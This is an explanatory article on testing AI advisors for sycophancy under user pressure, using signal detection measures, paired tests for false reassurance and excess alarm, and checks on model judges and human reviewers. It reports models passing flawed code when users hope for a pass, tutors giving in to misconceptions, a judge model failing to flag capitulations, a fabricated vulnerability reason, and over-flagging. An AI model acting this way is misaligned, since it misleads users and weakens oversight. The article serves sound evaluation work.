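A single accuracy figure can't show whether an advisor raises the alarm too rarely or too often. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that scored 65% and 64% on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

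With 100 changes of each kind, the estimated change in d′ is uncertain by about half a point either way, so the example doesn't rule out some loss of ability. The 0.49 rise in c is well outside its margin of error of about 0.25. If a model flags all or none of the cases, z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of cases, so 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101.

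The formulas also assume that the suspicion scores of flawed and sound cases are equally spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found unequal spreads for three models judging factual answers. A statistic that equals 1 when the spreads are equal was between 0.52 and 0.63 for the models trained to follow instructions. If it were 0.6 for the firewall advisor, a higher threshold alone would have reduced recall only to about 84%, so the fall to 78% would include some loss of ability. A tester can check by asking the advisor for a probability instead of a yes or no and comparing recall at several thresholds.

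Some models are also biased towards one answer word. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models for this and found that four had seemed reluctant to act largely because of a bias towards the word "no". A tester should therefore ask half the time whether the change is safe and half the time whether it has a flaw. If the question is always "is this safe?", a hopeful user's message might simply make the model say "yes" more often, which would look like leniency.

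### When a model flags nearly everything

When a model already flags almost every case, a large shift in its threshold can have little effect on its recall. Suppose a model flags 99 of 100 flawed changes and 97 of 100 sound ones. The rise in threshold that lowered the first advisor's recall by 12 points would lower this model's by only about 2, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it resists pressure. Harder cases would help, as long as the model gets some of the flawed and some of the sound ones right under the neutral request.

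Liu and Gao had this problem with models that flagged most functions, which is why they used their direction-aware measure as well as accuracy. The same idea works for a user's hopes:

S_pass = share of flawed cases passed when the user hopes for a pass − share passed under the neutral request

S_fail = share of sound cases flagged when the user hopes for a fail − share flagged under the neutral request

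A = S_pass − S_fail

Each shift can range from −1 to 1. It is positive if verdicts move towards what the user wants and negative if they move away from it. In the firewall example, S_pass is 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12. If the advisor flags 15 sound changes instead of 12 when the user hopes for a fail, S_fail is 0.03 and A is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. The advisor then shifts its verdicts more for a user who wants reassurance than for one who hopes for a fail.

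On Liu and Gao's first set of code, deepseek-chat's shift was about 0.11 for false assurances and −0.12 for false alarms, so A was roughly 0.23.

An advisor can score zero and still tell users what they want to hear, for example by passing 30 more flawed changes for one user and flagging 30 more sound ones for another. A tester should therefore report both shifts as well as their difference. Liu and Gao also warn that the measure reduces the original problem without removing it, since a model that already flags 97% of sound cases can't move more than three percentage points towards flagging.

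### What the verdicts leave out

A small net change in recall can hide many changed verdicts. Suppose an advisor correctly flags 90 of 100 flaws. If a hopeful user made it withdraw 8 of those flags and flag 8 of the 10 flaws it had missed, recall would stay at 90% even though 16 verdicts had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did something similar in the code experiment when the stated author changed. The tester should report the numbers of lost and gained flags separately and compare them with the number of verdicts that change between two sets of neutral runs.

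The advisor may also flag a flawed case for the wrong reason. One function in the study by Shahriar and colleagues crashed if a file contained duplicate names. GPT 5.2 called it safe under the neutral prompt. When a security engineer was the stated author, it called the function vulnerable but reported a memory fault that did not exist. A developer who followed that warning would have found nothing and might have trusted the next one less. It is therefore worth also calculating recall using only the flags that identify the real flaw.

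An advisor can also keep its verdict and soften the wording, as the model did in the reporting experiment by Balani and Panda. They also counted words that express doubt. When the data gave good evidence of no effect, answers to a neutral request averaged 3.8 such words, and answers to a request to build a positive case averaged 1.4. Counting words is crude, since an answer can be cautious without using any word on the list. A better test might be to hide the final verdict, show the rest of the answer to staff who don't know which user received it, and ask them what they would do next.

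### Who scores the answers

The tester can ask the advisor for its verdict in a fixed format, such as "pass" or "flag", and count the verdicts automatically. Judging the advisor's reasons and tone requires reading the full response, and many researchers use a second model for this because it is cheap. That model may be too lenient to notice when the advisor has yielded to the user's hopes.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tutor simulated students who defended a misconception. The students claimed that their notes agreed with them, asked the tutor not to say they were wrong, or used advanced jargon to justify the mistake. The same two models judged whether each tutor had given in. The researchers settled all 530 cases where the models disagreed and checked 100 where they agreed.

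By the final labels, GPT-5.2 gave in 322 times as a tutor, and as a judge it flagged none of these answers. Leniency towards polite, hedged answers probably explains more of this than bias towards its own answers, because it also passed 200 of 210 answers in which, according to the reviewers, Claude had given in. These seem to be mainly disputed cases, so they exaggerate how often the judge missed Claude's failures. It did flag 120 of Claude's answers.

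Two judges catch some of these errors but not all. In 98 usable cases on which the judges agreed, the reviewers found 10 answers that both had wrongly passed. If the judges missed the same share across all cases, the tutors gave in about 23% of the time, not the reported 14%. A company that uses a model as a judge should have people read a random sample of the answers it passes, as well as the disputed ones.

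The judge should not know what the user hoped for unless it needs the whole conversation. In *Context Over Content*, graders that became more lenient did not mention the sentence about consequences in their reasoning, so reading their explanations would not have revealed the problem. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their first judge only the model's answer. This prevents the judge from reacting to the prompt, but makes it harder for the judge to recognise an answer that abandons an earlier correction.

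### Testing each model again

A good result for one model is weak evidence about another, even when they share a name. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters and found that one tended not to act while the other acted too readily. A company should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model, as Wang also advises.

Results may not carry over to other work either. Dong and colleagues found that a model's readiness to act on questions about everyday tools did not consistently predict its readiness on other tests. The criterion, c, also depends on the mix of cases, so values of 0.2 on firewall changes and 0.4 on audit estimates don't show that the audit advisor is more reluctant. Comparisons between users are safest when the set of cases is the same.

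### Testing the advisor and its user together

An unbiased advisor could still fail in practice if its users accept every all-clear and argue with every warning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, so the same measures can apply to the user and the advisor as a pair. The tester gives users some deliberately wrong verdicts and counts how many they correct.

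*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people used an AI agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw but passed the available checks, which participants had been told covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such flaws. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the flaw, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking staff how confident they are would not reveal much. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though finding and fixing a flaw itself takes time.

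The order of the tasks may also affect the result. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that a seeded error puts people on guard briefly. A test with many errors close together could therefore make staff look more careful than they normally are. To resemble everyday work with a good advisor, a test would need fewer errors and many more cases than the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

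A test of whether reassurance is especially persuasive has to include both wrong all-clears and wrong warnings. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* compared the two. Readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormal finding and in 76% of those where it had raised a false alarm, which gives no sign that they accepted all-clears more readily. But the six-point gap means little, because the two kinds of error involved different images and the figures for false alarms add up to more than 100% (76% followed and 30% not followed).

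A fairer comparison would use pairs of firewall changes, each with a flawed version and a sound one. Some staff would see the flawed version with a wrong all-clear, and others the sound version with a wrong warning. The tester would give a random half of the staff a small bonus for each change they release, so that they have more reason to hope for an all-clear. If 16 of 20 people with the bonus accept a wrong all-clear and only 11 of 20 without it do, the bonus may explain the difference, though a real test would need more people. If 16 of 20 accept it in both groups, the all-clear may be hard to disprove.

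The tester should also include correct verdicts, because people can reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the American public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook a problem the AI fails to mention, which is the main worry with a wrong all-clear.

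The advisor and staff together can do much worse than the advisor alone. Suppose staff accept 80% of wrong all-clears and dismiss 10% of correct warnings. When the request shows that staff hope for a pass, the firewall advisor misses 22 of 100 flaws and correctly warns about the other 78. Staff then accept about 18 of the wrong all-clears and dismiss about 8 of the correct warnings, so roughly 25 flaws reach the network. With the neutral request, the same staff would let 17 through.

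If a company runs such a test on live work, someone outside the team needs a list of the planted errors and the authority to stop them before they do harm.

### The matching test for too much alarm

The simplest way to pass a test for false reassurance is to flag everything, so every such test needs a matching test for excess alarm, with the same number of cases and the same standard of proof. The tester uses the sound cases and a user who hopes they will fail, such as a manager who wants a bigger budget or an investigator who has already accused someone. The commercial models in Wang's study would have looked nearly perfect if the test had included only requests for a lower estimate, but their main weakness appeared when a colleague asked for a more cautious one.

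People need the same test, since a false warning can sway them too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. A company that tests only its senior staff could miss this problem.

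The company should decide in advance how large a shift it will tolerate in either direction. The confidence interval should then exclude a loss of more than, say, five points. Requiring only "no significant difference" is a poor standard, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference even if the advisor is biased. If 6% of verdicts change by chance between runs, an unbiased advisor would need about 190 flawed cases for an 80% chance of passing, and about as many sound cases for the opposite test.

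Finally, an advisor that never changes its mind would show no shift, so the test should include some users who bring real evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that stopping AI graders from reacting to outside claims can also remove helpful corrections. In the firewall test, one user could hope for a pass and attach a record showing that a second firewall blocks the exposed connection. If the record is genuine and answers the concern, the advisor should withdraw its warning, even though that is what the user wanted.
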